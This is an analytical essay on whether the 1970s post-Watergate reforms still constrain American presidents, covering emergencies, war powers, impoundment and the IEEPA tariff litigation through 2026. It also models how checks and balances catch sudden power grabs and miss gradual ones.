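Between 1973 and 1978 Congress passed a set of laws meant to keep later presidents from doing what Nixon and his predecessors had done. If those laws still work, Watergate left the presidency itself weaker, as the resilient checks narrative would suggest. If presidents have found ways around them, Watergate's main effect was to punish Nixon, and Schlesinger was right to call Congress's recovery make-believe.

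Five of the six main laws are still in force, though most of them restrain presidents less than Congress intended.

| Law | What it required | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution (1973) | Presidents must report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and stop after 60 days unless Congress authorises the fighting. Both chambers can order an earlier withdrawal without the president's signature. | In force, but Trump kept up military operations against Iran past the deadline and disregarded a resolution from both chambers telling him to withdraw. |
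| Impoundment Control Act (1974) | Presidents must spend what Congress appropriates unless Congress agrees within 45 days to cancel it. | In force, but the Supreme Court provisionally let Trump withhold $4 billion in 2025. |
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | Presidents must declare an emergency openly, name the powers they are using and renew it every year. Both chambers can end it by majority vote. | In force, but ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes two thirds of both chambers. |
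| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | The government needs an order from a special court to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. | In force. A 2008 amendment allowed the collection of foreigners' messages, including those they exchange with Americans, without individual warrants. |
| Independent counsel law (1978) | Judges choose the prosecutor who investigates senior officials. | Expired in 1999. |
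| Inspector General Act (1978) | Watchdogs inside agencies report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and presidents must explain to Congress why they dismiss one. | In force, but Trump fired about seventeen in one night without the required notice. |

### How *INS v. Chadha* changed the arithmetic

Congress couldn't foresee every abuse, so it kept the power to step in later. The War Powers Resolution, the National Emergencies Act and part of the Impoundment Control Act contained legislative vetoes.

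In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, ruling 7 to 2 for Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had stayed in the United States after his visa ran out. An immigration judge had let him remain, but in 1975 the House used a legislative veto to overrule the judge. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and sending it to the president. Justice Byron White, dissenting, pointed out that nearly 200 laws contained legislative vetoes.

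Burger had the stronger argument about the text. The Constitution requires Congress to send the president resolutions as well as bills, so that it can't avoid a veto by calling a bill something else. But Congress had given presidents a good deal of power on the condition that it could overrule their decisions without passing a new law, and after *Chadha* presidents generally kept the power without the condition. *Slaughter* had a similar effect on the independent agencies 43 years later.

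Before *Chadha*, if every member voted, Congress needed 218 votes in the House and 51 in the Senate to end a national emergency. In 1985, Congress amended the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. To override a veto, it needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is 72 and 16 more than before.

### The border-wall emergency of 2019

Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion to build a wall on the Mexican border, and after a 35-day government shutdown he got $1.375 billion. On February 15, 2019, he signed the spending bill and declared a national emergency, which let him take another $3.6 billion that Congress had set aside for military construction.

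The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency. On March 14 the Senate agreed, 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans joining the Democrats. Under the law as Congress wrote it in 1976, the emergency would have ended that day, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two thirds, so the Senate did not vote on an override. Both chambers passed a second resolution that autumn, and Trump vetoed it too. The Senate voted first on that override and fell seven votes short, 53 to 36.

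The Republicans who voted against Trump knew he would veto the resolution, so their protest carried fairly little risk. Some of them might have backed him if their votes had decided the outcome. But nine of the twelve would have had to switch for the emergency to survive the Senate vote, so Congress probably would have ended it under the old rule. However, Congress never used that rule to end an emergency in the seven years it was available, which suggests that its members don't object much to most emergencies.

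Joe Biden ended the emergency on January 20, 2021. Trump declared a new one at the same border on the day he returned to office.

### About fifty emergencies

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers presidents were still using under four old emergencies, one dating from 1933. Many of the statutes that grant emergency powers remained available for the next declaration, so Neustadt overstated the change when he said Congress had repealed most of those powers. Roughly fifty newer emergencies are in force today.

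The annual renewal has become a formality, though it was meant to make presidents reconsider each emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 33 emergencies declared between November 1979 and the week of the September 11 attacks. Trump renewed nine of them in the year to June 2026, including the oldest, which Jimmy Carter declared when Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Another Iran emergency, from 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended.

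The total overstates the problem, because most of these emergencies freeze the property of foreign officials, drug traffickers or armed groups, and Congress generally approves. Emergencies used for domestic policy are more troubling. In *One Emergency After Another*, Diamond (2026) counted orders and proclamations containing the word "emergency", excluding those based on the main sanctions law. In his first year back in office, Trump issued about as many as any other president this century did in a whole presidency. The method is crude, and Diamond thinks it misses a lot, including National Guard deployments and actions by individual agencies.

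His clearest example is the "National Energy Emergency" that Trump declared on his first day back in office, saying the country was producing too little energy. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews while the administration was trying to stop new wind farms, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of electricity. A court that saw the contradiction might still be unable to do much, because judges often treat the decision to declare an emergency as a political question outside their authority, and nearly a hundred statutory provisions require only a declaration to take effect.

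### The War Powers Resolution in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, without a vote in Congress. Trump reported the operation on March 2, so the 60-day limit ran out on May 1. That day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated" on April 7, when a ceasefire began.

American ships were blockading Iran's ports at the time, however, and had fired on an Iranian vessel on April 19. The 60-day clock also covers forces in situations where fighting is clearly imminent (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*), and Trump had repeatedly threatened to resume the attack. But presidents of both parties had set precedents for him. Barack Obama's lawyers argued that seven months of air strikes on Libya in 2011 weren't "hostilities". Biden treated each round of strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria as a separate operation with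 its own 60 days, which the lawyer Brian Finucane calls "salami slicing".

Congress then tried the resolution's other mechanism, the order to withdraw. The House passed one on June 3, by 215 votes to 208. The Senate followed on June 23, by 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favour and two absent (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Both chambers had passed joint resolutions to end American involvement in Yemen in 2019 and to restrain Trump on Iran in 2020, but he vetoed both. In 2026 they used a concurrent resolution for the first time. Concurrent resolutions don't go to the president, which is why most lawyers think they have had no binding force since *Chadha*.

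Trump called the vote "meaningless". By mid-July he had refused to withdraw and had resumed bombing (Finucane and Bridgeman, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, 2026). The Senate rejected another measure later that month and a third in September, 49 to 50 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*, 2026). On November 19, two weeks after an election in which the war had hurt Republicans badly, the outgoing Senate voted down another, 51 to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*).

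This is a very bad result for a law meant to give Congress the last word on war. Anderson, a former government lawyer, thinks the law still matters a little, because Trump bothered to argue that he had complied and because a president who needs money for a long war can't ignore Congress forever. In *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026), he adds that votes like the one in June can have legal effects even if they aren't law. Government lawyers defend unauthorised wars partly by claiming that Congress has accepted them for two centuries, and a formal vote to withdraw makes that claim harder to sustain. Some judges have also suggested that they might hear a war powers case if Congress and the president had reached a "constitutional impasse". The Senate's later votes make the impasse look less clear than it did in June.

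### Money, wiretaps and watchdogs

The Impoundment Control Act combined the rival bills of 1973. Congress applied Sam Ervin's rule when a president wanted to cancel spending permanently. It applied the House's weaker rule, under which one chamber had to object to stop the president, when he only wanted to delay spending.

*Chadha* made Congress's veto over spending delays unenforceable, but in this case the president lost power too. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress would never have let presidents delay spending for policy reasons without keeping a veto, so it struck down the power to delay along with the veto. Congress then wrote the ban on such delays into law. If courts had also struck down emergency powers along with the vetoes attached to them, *Chadha* might have weakened presidents.

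The rule on cancelling money has a loophole. The president may hold funds for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel them, and most funds expire if nobody has committed them by September 30. In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The money would expire before the 45 days ended, so he didn't need Congress to agree. Aid groups sued over the $4 billion covered by the Supreme Court's order, and the justices indicated that the act probably doesn't let private groups bring such a case. The act does let the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, go to court, but the office did so only once in the act's first fifty years.

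Surveillance law has held up better. Before 1978, presidents wiretapped people inside the United States for national security without a judge's approval. The government now generally needs a court order to target someone inside the country. George W. Bush evaded that rule after September 11, and in 2008 Congress legalised much of what he had done. Agencies may collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and the FBI may search those messages for information about Americans. In April 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant for those searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

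Even so, the remaining oversight seems to have some effect. After the special court and members of Congress complained, the FBI's searches for Americans fell from about three million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for more than half of the 2021 figure, so the improvement is smaller than it looks, but still large.

Congress itself let the independent counsel law expire in 1999, when few members of either party would defend it. Lawrence Walsh's investigation of Iran-Contra had infuriated Republicans, and Kenneth Starr's investigation of Bill Clinton, which expanded from a land deal to an affair, had infuriated Democrats. Independent counsels had large budgets, no deadline and only one target each, and many people who cared about accountability had concluded that the law did more harm than the misconduct it was meant to address. The attorney general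 now appoints special counsels under Justice Department rules, and the president can fire the attorney general.

Inspectors general have spread from a dozen agencies to more than seventy. They still audit programmes and uncover fraud, and presidents mostly don't object to that work. Congress tightened the rules on dismissal in 2008 and again in 2022, after Trump had fired several inspectors general in his first term. He fired others in January 2025 despite the tighter rules.

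### How a restraint became a tariff power

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, began as another of these reforms. Congress wanted to limit the 1917 law that Franklin Roosevelt had cited when he closed the banks. Nixon's lawyers had also cited that law in court to defend the 10 percent surcharge he put on imports in 1971. IEEPA confined the old law to wartime and gave the president a narrower power for peacetime emergencies, which he could use only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A House committee said that emergencies are by nature "rare and brief".

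Presidents found the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) convenient for imposing sanctions, and used it for 31 of the first 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list. Congress rarely objected, because most members liked the sanctions. No president used the law to impose a tariff in its first 48 years.

In February 2025 Trump used it to tax goods from China, Canada and Mexico, saying they had failed to stop the flow of fentanyl. In April he added tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every country. This time he declared an emergency over the trade deficit, which the United States has run every year since the 1970s.

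Congress could have ended either emergency, subject to a veto. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April to end the one concerning Canada. The law forces a vote within a set number of calendar days, but House Republican leaders had already avoided one by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session didn't count as calendar days for this purpose.

Small businesses, including an Illinois toy company called Learning Resources, and a group of states sued. They won in the lower courts, but the government kept collecting the money while it appealed. During the Supreme Court argument in November, Justice Gorsuch described "a one-way ratchet toward the gradual but continual accretion of power", because he worried that Congress could never override a veto to take such a power back.

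On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The government had relied on a phrase that lets the president "regulate" importation, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the words "cannot bear such weight" (Howe 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*). The law never mentions tariffs, and the government couldn't name any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The same phrase also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of the law unconstitutional.

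Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a decision of great economic or political importance. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case. The ruling therefore settles what IEEPA means, but it is a weaker guide to how the Court will treat other vague laws.

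### What replaced the tariffs

Trump was furious, but he obeyed and ended the IEEPA tariffs by executive order. He turned instead to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before. It allows tariffs of up to 15 percent to deal with serious balance-of-payments problems, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends them. The 10 percent tariff Trump imposed on most of the world would expire on July 24.

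Nobody expected Congress to extend an unpopular tax just before an election, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. Trade lawyers correctly expected the administration to switch to Section 301 of the same act, which allows tariffs on countries that treat American commerce unfairly. The government has to investigate first, but the law sets no maximum rate and no 150-day limit. On July 23 the administration announced tariffs of 10 and 12.5 percent on most imports, effective the next day, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. Section 301 tariffs are supposed to respond to what a particular country has done, but dozens of countries received one of the same two rates, so it looks as if the administration chose the rates before it investigated.

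The IEEPA tariffs had been in force for about a year, and importers had paid more than $200 billion by outside estimates. The government had to start refunding the money. Monthly tariff revenue fell from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April, and Wiseman says tariffs have gone, at least temporarily, "from a windfall to a drain on the Treasury". The refunds go to the companies that paid the tax at the border, but shoppers who paid higher prices because of it have no similar claim.

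### Did the president lose?

The ruling is about the strongest evidence that defenders of the resilient checks narrative could cite. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, carried an assessment that called it "a sharp rebuke". A conservative Court struck down the president's signature economic policy, two of his own appointees voted against him, and he complied. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Learning Resources and the limits of the foreign affairs paradigm* notes that even Justice Kavanaugh's dissent rested on the wording of the statute. None of the nine justices suggested that presidents have inherent power to set tariffs simply because trade involves foreign countries.

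The ruling also took away the speed Trump valued. Under IEEPA, he could threaten a country with a new tariff and impose it the same day. Section 301 requires an investigation first, and importers can challenge the findings.

Someone who shares Schlesinger's view would point to the tariffs in force in August 2026. The average American tariff was about 2.5 percent before 2025. By August 2026, even after Trump's clear defeat in the Supreme Court, most imports faced a new tariff of 10 percent or more that Congress had never voted for. Kavanaugh had predicted this, writing that the decision "might not substantially constrain" presidents because other laws could justify most of the same tariffs after a few more procedural steps. Trade deals that Trump had extracted with the original tariffs also remained after those tariffs ended.

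The Court's ruling left the president with less power than he had claimed, and about as much as his predecessors had assumed they had. He then got most of the tariff policy back by using powers that Congress had delegated in 1974. By Higgs's standard this is a ratchet, because there was a real retreat but tariffs still settled far above where they would otherwise have been. The Court did not cause the ratchet, since it could rule only that Trump had used the wrong statute, and Congress had left several others available to him.

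### Reforms on offer in late 2026

The best-known proposal on emergencies would make a declaration lapse after 30 days unless both chambers voted to approve it, so inaction by Congress would end an emergency instead of letting it continue. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because a declaration can expire without the president's signature. Committees in both chambers backed versions of the idea in 2024, but neither became law. Trump would almost certainly veto it now, as Diamond says. In 2025 the White House threatened to veto a similar bill, which would end new tariffs after 60 days unless Congress voted to approve them. A president may also be able to avoid a time limit by using another law, as happened when Section 122's 150-day limit worked as written and the president moved to a law without one.

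Diamond would rather rely on judges for now. He wants them to take a "harder look" at emergency actions by demanding evidence and asking whether the stated reason is the real one. Some already have. A judge Trump appointed blocked him from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon, finding his reasons "untethered to facts". But a judge can do little when a statute requires only that the president declare an emergency.

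The new Democratic majorities will be too small to overcome a filibuster or a veto on Iran. Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to wait for bills that Trump can't easily refuse. There is a precedent in Yemen, where Congress couldn't override his veto in 2019, but the same coalition later got some limits into the annual defence bill, and he had to accept them to get the rest of the bill. To use that leverage, Democrats would have to be willing to hold up money for the armed forces during a war.

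NIAC Action, an Iranian American advocacy group, has sued to have the Iran war declared unconstitutional, according to *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026). A plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury, which is difficult for people who object to a war in general. Soldiers facing deployment may be better placed to sue, since they had more success getting courts to hear their cases during Vietnam.

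Other proposals would stop presidents from withholding money until the authority to spend it expires, and would give inspectors general more protection. In 2021 the House passed a package that included both, but the Senate never took it up. Since *Slaughter*, courts might strike down a law forbidding presidents to fire inspectors general without cause. A constitutional amendment could bring back the legislative veto, but passing one would be even harder than overriding a veto.

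Presidents signed five of the six reforms of the 1970s. Congress enacted the sixth, the War Powers Resolution, by overriding Nixon's veto, with four votes to spare in the House, eighteen days after he had Archibald Cox fired. Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter signed four of the other five, limiting their own power as well as their successors'. Unless Trump's support among Republicans in Congress collapses as Nixon's did, the next chance for comparable reforms probably won't come until a president is willing to sign such limits, in January 2029 at the earliest.

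## Whether checks catch large steps and miss small ones

The tariff case fits a pattern that people on both sides of the argument could accept. American checks seem fairly good at stopping a president who openly breaks a rule, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills, but they may be much worse at stopping presidential power from growing in small, arguably legal steps. If so, the victories in the resilient checks narrative are real, but most of the growth in presidential power met little resistance. Whether this pattern holds also affects how worried to be about AI, which a president could use to take power all at once or to gather it over many years.

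If checks have missed small steps, presidential power must have grown, but nobody has a direct measure of it. Researchers have instead counted presidents' orders, calculated how often presidents win in the Supreme Court, and asked experts how well Congress and the courts restrain them. The results differ on whether presidential power has grown.

### Counting orders

The number of executive orders a president signs is a poor measure of power. Franklin Roosevelt signed about 300 a year and Barack Obama about 35, but few people would conclude that Obama had a ninth of Roosevelt's power. Many of Roosevelt's orders dealt with minor personnel matters, and recent presidents do much of their work through other documents. Obama's 2012 programme to protect people who had come to the country illegally as children rested on a memorandum, so it is not included in a count of executive orders.

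Kaufman and Rogowski's larger collection avoids that problem by including memoranda, proclamations and other directives. Rogowski told the Niskanen Center in 2023 that the rate rose under Theodore Roosevelt, William Howard Taft and Woodrow Wilson, slipped a little in the 1920s, and then stayed fairly level until about 1990. He said it rose again under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and once more around 2017, to the highest rate in American history.

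This series rose three times and fell once, slightly, which looks like a ratchet. But the timing doesn't fit Schlesinger's account. He thought the presidency grew most after 1941, when the series was flat, and his theory implies that it should have weakened in the 1990s, when the series rose.

Some of the recent increase in directives comes from presidents reversing each other. Rogowski said that a large share of the directives recent presidents issue in their first days revoke a predecessor's order or restore an older one. If one president bans something, the next allows it, and a third bans it again, the count rises by three even though presidents have gained no new power. Agencies also write far more rules than they did fifty years ago, and Rogowski couldn't say how that growth compared with the growth in presidential directives. A count of directives also leaves out any power that a president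 holds but hasn't used.

### Presidents in the Supreme Court

Epstein and Posner (2018), in *The Decline of Supreme Court Deference to the President*, found that presidents' win rate in the Supreme Court peaked at nearly 80 percent under Ronald Reagan and then fell for decades. That is the opposite of what we would expect if presidents had outgrown the courts. It is also hard to reconcile with Posner's own argument, in *The Executive Unbound*, that courts do little to constrain presidents.

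The Washington Post's *Trump has the worst record at the Supreme Court of any modern president* (2020) traced the start of the decline in presidents' win rates at the Court to George H. W. Bush. The decline sped up under Obama and in Trump's first term, when both presidents fell far below the historical norm of 65 percent. Trump did badly even though the Court was becoming more Republican.

This is good evidence that the Court became less deferential, but a president can lose a larger share of cases and still gain power. Suppose one president takes ten disputed actions and wins eight of the lawsuits, while a later president takes forty and wins twenty. The win rate falls from 80 percent to 50, but the later president keeps more than twice as many of the disputed powers. Epstein and Posner looked for evidence that presidents had begun to overreach more and found none. They thought it more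 likely that the Court had grown more assertive and that presidents now faced an elite group of private lawyers who specialise in Supreme Court cases. Their study came out well before 2025, when the number of disputed actions rose steeply.

A win rate also gives every case the same weight and leaves out presidential actions that nobody could challenge in court. Brown and Epstein (2023), in *Presidential Studies Quarterly*, asked whether an overreaching, partisan Court would be worse than an overreaching president. If justices mostly rule against presidents of the other party, the average win rate could be low even if a president with a friendly Court met little resistance.

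### V-Dem's scores for Congress and the courts

The Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg tries to measure the checks themselves. According to its steering committee, V-Dem asks experts on each country to score detailed questions about it, usually with five or more experts per question, and combines their answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. *Visualizing the erosion of American democracy* summarises the index of legislative constraints as covering whether the legislature and oversight bodies can question the executive, investigate it and hold it to account. The judicial index covers whether the executive respects court rulings and whether judges are independent.

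*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reported that the American score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in more than a century. The judicial score fell from 0.90 to 0.84, the lowest since 1900. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds elections and civil liberties, the United States dropped from 0.75 to 0.57. V-Dem's steering committee counted only 36 larger one-year falls among the 25,464 annual country scores in the data. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded. The Pew Research Center compared three ratings of American democracy, including V-Dem's, and found notable declines in all three in 2025.

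The earlier scores don't show a presidency gradually escaping its checks. During Trump's first term the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.85 to 0.73, returning the country to its 1976 level. So the score had risen substantially between Watergate and Trump's first election, a period that includes the years when Schlesinger called Congress's recovery make-believe.

A follower of Schlesinger could answer that the experts score how Congress behaves, not how much power it has already given away. If Congress grants the president a broad emergency power and then holds vigorous hearings on other subjects for thirty years, its score will be high the whole time. This omission is serious because delegation is one of the main ways the presidency has grown. Better protection for civil liberties can also raise the broader index while the president's powers expand.

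V-Dem's range for the 2025 Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so the fall is much larger than the stated uncertainty. But the range doesn't account for errors that most of the experts share, for instance if dislike of Trump biased their answers.

Part of the fall may also be temporary. The score for whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. In 2023 a Republican House faced a Democratic president, while in 2025 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers. The score will probably recover somewhat when Democratic committees start work in January 2027. The 2025 index also leaves out the midterms, because V-Dem scores the quality of elections only in election years. Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, called the midterms "a critical test" in a V-Dem press release.

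Presidents have become busier, but the Supreme Court became less deferential, and experts considered the checks healthy until quite recently. This only modestly supports the idea that presidential power has grown steadily since the Second World War. But all three measures could easily miss small gains in power that provoked no lawsuit or hearing.

### Why flagrant acts draw a response

Flagrant acts usually hurt specific people. When Truman seized the steel mills, their owners could show a judge exactly what they had lost. If the government secretly copies the messages of ten million people, each of them loses very little, and none of them knows they have grounds to complain.

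Checks also work better when the rule is simple. Judges, officers and voters would all recognise that a president who cancelled an election had broken the law. It is also illegal for a president to leave an acting official in a post for a few weeks too long, but few people could name the time limit, and lawyers can argue about when it began to run.

Opponents then have to act together. A president can easily replace one official who refuses an order, but not ten thousand who refuse at once, so each official wants to know what the others will do. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for something that lets people coordinate without discussing it. A shocking event can serve as one, as the firing of Archibald Cox did in 1973, but a slightly broader reading of an old statute does not.

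The money and effort needed to challenge a president's action also don't shrink in proportion to the offence. Suppose a civil liberties group needs 3 units of money and effort to challenge any action. An action that would do the group 10 units of harm is worth fighting. If the president instead takes ten actions that each do it 1 unit of harm, no single fight is worthwhile on its own, and a sensible group may accept all 10 units of harm without challenging any of them. It would do better to fight one if a victory would set a precedent against the rest.

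In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) drew on sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States and concluded that small abuses "divide and disorient oppositions". Some opponents may see a threat to democracy while others see a policy they dislike, and anyone who warns of the threat early risks looking hysterical.

Even an alert court may let small steps through. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which an executive keeps claiming more authority and a court can permanently stop the expansion at any point. In the model, the court is always willing to allow a little more because it wants the executive to be able to handle crises, and a permanent limit might prove too tight. An earlier version by Howell and colleagues, from 2020, concludes, "Separated powers cannot permanently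 constrain individual ambitions."

That conclusion depends heavily on the court's refusal being permanent. A real court can reject one claim, accept the next and change its mind in a later crisis, which makes refusing much less risky. But a president who loses can come back with a new claim, so real refusals also achieve less than in the model.

Checks can fail to stop a step even when it is large and visible. In 1942 Roosevelt signed an order under which the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast, and the government held them in camps. This was done openly, yet Congress supported the policy, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal in 1944. The victims were an unpopular minority during a war, so few people with power wanted to defend them. Much of what Trump did in 2025 was also large and public, and a Congress controlled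 by his own party mostly let it pass.

Checks sometimes catch small steps too. The special surveillance court could object to the FBI's searches for Americans' messages because it reviewed the programme regularly. Like that review, routine audits and reports don't depend on scandal or outrage to prompt them.

### Abuses missing from the record

People who defend American checks often begin with a list of presidents who overreached and lost. This method is flawed because the list can include only abuses that became known, and the checks that reverse abuses also help expose them.

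In a hypothetical example, presidents commit 100 abuses, 20 flagrant and 80 quiet. The public learns of all the flagrant ones, and checks reverse 18 of them. It learns of only 8 quiet ones, and checks reverse 4 of those. A historian counting only the publicly known abuses would find that checks reversed 22 of 28, or 79 percent, when the actual rate was 22 percent.

Nobody knows how many quiet abuses are missing from the historical record, but some of the known ones came out partly by luck. The FBI's campaign against civil rights and antiwar groups became public because burglars happened to choose an office that held files on it. If it took that much luck to expose one programme, others may well have stayed hidden.

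Some abuses are on the list even though they lasted for decades. Frank Church's Senate committee found that telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945, without warrants. The practice grew out of wartime censorship, and officials persuaded the companies to continue after the war. It ended in May 1975, when Congress was already investigating the intelligence agencies. By then the government had been collecting telegrams for thirty years, though a historian could still count the ending as a success for congressional oversight. The Japanese American camps emptied mainly because the war was ending, and Congress's apology in 1988 is hard to count as a check.

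The record also leaves out actions presidents never tried because, as Christenson and Kriner argue, they feared the public reaction. Counting these as successes for the checks would raise the success rate again. A list of episodes therefore can't show how often checks work, and it is least informative about small steps, which people are less likely to notice.

### One step of ten or ten steps of one

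A simple model with invented numbers helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a president wants 10 units of new power and can take them all at once or one at a time. Checks have a 90 percent chance of reversing the single large step, but only a 10 percent chance of reversing each small one.

A president who takes the large step has a one in ten chance of keeping all 10 units, which is 1 unit on average. A president who takes ten small steps keeps 9 units on average. The checks may still seem to be working in the second case, because the chance that all ten steps survive is only 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so opponents have about a 65 percent chance of blocking at least one. They can win a real victory this way and still leave the president with nearly all 10 units.

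The result changes a great deal if one defeat affects the other steps.

| Route | Effect of a successful check | Average power kept |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 10, with a 90% chance of reversal | Reverses the whole step | 1.0 |
| Ten steps of 1, each with a 10% chance | Reverses that step only | 9.0 |
| Ten steps of 1, each with a 10% chance | Stops later steps but leaves earlier ones in place | 5.9 |
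| Ten steps of 1, each with a 10% chance | Stops later steps and reverses all earlier ones | 3.5 |

In the last case, the president keeps either everything or nothing. The gradual route still does better than the sudden one, but by a factor of three and a half instead of nine. If the checks caught each small step 21 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, the advantage would disappear.

### Which assumptions the two sides dispute

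Defenders of the resilient checks narrative would say that a president's defeat on one issue often limits the president on others. A court ruling sets a precedent for similar cases, and an election can remove the president from office. The Watergate hearings, prompted by a burglary, also exposed the White House's attempt to use the tax authorities against its opponents. Schlesinger's followers would expect defeats to stay narrow, like the impoundment rulings of 1973, each of which covered a single statute.

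The 65 percent figure also assumes that the outcome of each step is independent of the others, but the same judges and members of Congress may face all ten. Suppose the Court has a 10 percent chance of being vigilant and reversing every step, and a 90 percent chance of being passive and reversing none. Each step still has a 10 percent chance of reversal, but the chance that opponents win at least once falls from 65 percent to 10 percent. Even if one defeat undid all ten steps, the president would keep 9 units on average.

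The outcome also depends on whether opponents get better or worse at resisting. Suppose the chance of catching a step starts at 10 percent and the president loses everything at the first defeat. If opponents learn from experience and the chance rises by two points with each step, the president keeps about 1.2 units on average. If each step weakens the checks and the chance falls by one point, the president keeps about 5.7.

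Foreign experience somewhat supports the second version. In *How Autocratization Unfolds*, Sato and colleagues studied the order in which 31 features of democracy declined across 63 episodes since 1900. Legislatures and courts generally weakened first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. By the time a leader interferes with voting, the institutions best placed to object may already be weak. But this order also means that elections stay fairly honest for some time after the courts and legislature have stopped resisting.

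Both starting probabilities are also open to dispute. The Japanese American camps and the events of 2025 suggest that 90 percent is too high for large steps when the president has Congress's support. The true figure for small steps could be well above or below 10 percent, and is very hard to estimate because the record has gaps.

### Slow takeovers abroad

If flagrant acts provoke more resistance, people who want power should learn to avoid them, and Bermeo finds signs that they have. Coups against democracies have become much rarer since the 1960s. The share of successful coups whose leaders promised to hold elections and restore democracy soon rose from 35 percent before 1990 to 85 percent afterward. Blatant fraud on election day has declined too, and she quotes one observer's remark that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". In a milder American example of the same behavior,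 Kaufman and Rogowski find that presidents turn to less visible directives when the other party controls Congress.

Large steps that succeed can be hard to reverse. Bermeo looked at twelve successful coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders had promised a return to democracy. Elections followed five months to more than six years later, and the coup-makers or their favoured candidates won half of those that Western observers judged acceptable. Only Lesotho later recorded a substantial improvement in political and civil rights. So the model's 90 percent can apply only to the chance of stopping a seizure early, and the chance of reversing it is much lower once the new rulers are secure.

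Ecuador shows how far a leader can get through smaller steps. Rafael Correa became president in 2007 and asked voters to approve an assembly to write a new constitution, which 82 percent did. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Voters approved the constitution the next year, and by 2013 Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, enough to amend the constitution. In December 2015 the legislature voted to abolish presidential term limits. Dissolving Congress was a large step, but voters had approved the assembly that did it, so Correa could present it as the will of the people.

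Correa's chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, turned against him, and in 2018 Ecuadorians voted to restore term limits. Turkey, Bermeo's other main example, has had no such reversal. But Bermeo was fairly optimistic, arguing that current forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than older ones.

### How often countries turn back

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies 98 cases in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022 in which a substantial loss of democracy led fairly directly to a substantial recovery. These turnarounds made up 48 percent of all episodes in which countries had become less democratic, and 70 percent of those in the past thirty years. In 93 percent of the turnarounds, the country ended up about as democratic as before or more so.

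This is strong evidence against the claim that checks always miss power gained in small steps. Many recent declines in democracies were gradual and had a legal façade, yet countries reversed recent declines more often than earlier ones. In the model's terms, a late defeat for the leader often undid most of the earlier steps. The 93 percent figure somewhat overstates recovery, though, because a country had to recover substantially to count as a turnaround.

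Democracy often recovered only after checks had failed for years. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in a democracy, 39 passed through a period of authoritarian rule first. In *U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief, Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg report that democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 declines since 1994 with known outcomes. About half of the democracies that broke down recovered, usually within four to six years of the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, none regained its former level of democracy if the decline had lasted more than a decade.

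Nord and Lindberg find that legislatures did little to stop a democratic decline once it had begun. Independent courts helped, and so did elections in which the opposition united, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compares democracies that survived leaders who weakened them with similar ones that didn't. The survivors benefited from their leaders' serious mistakes, such as major policy blunders. Some of the reversals therefore look more like the result of luck than of strong institutions, and a more careful leader might have kept power.

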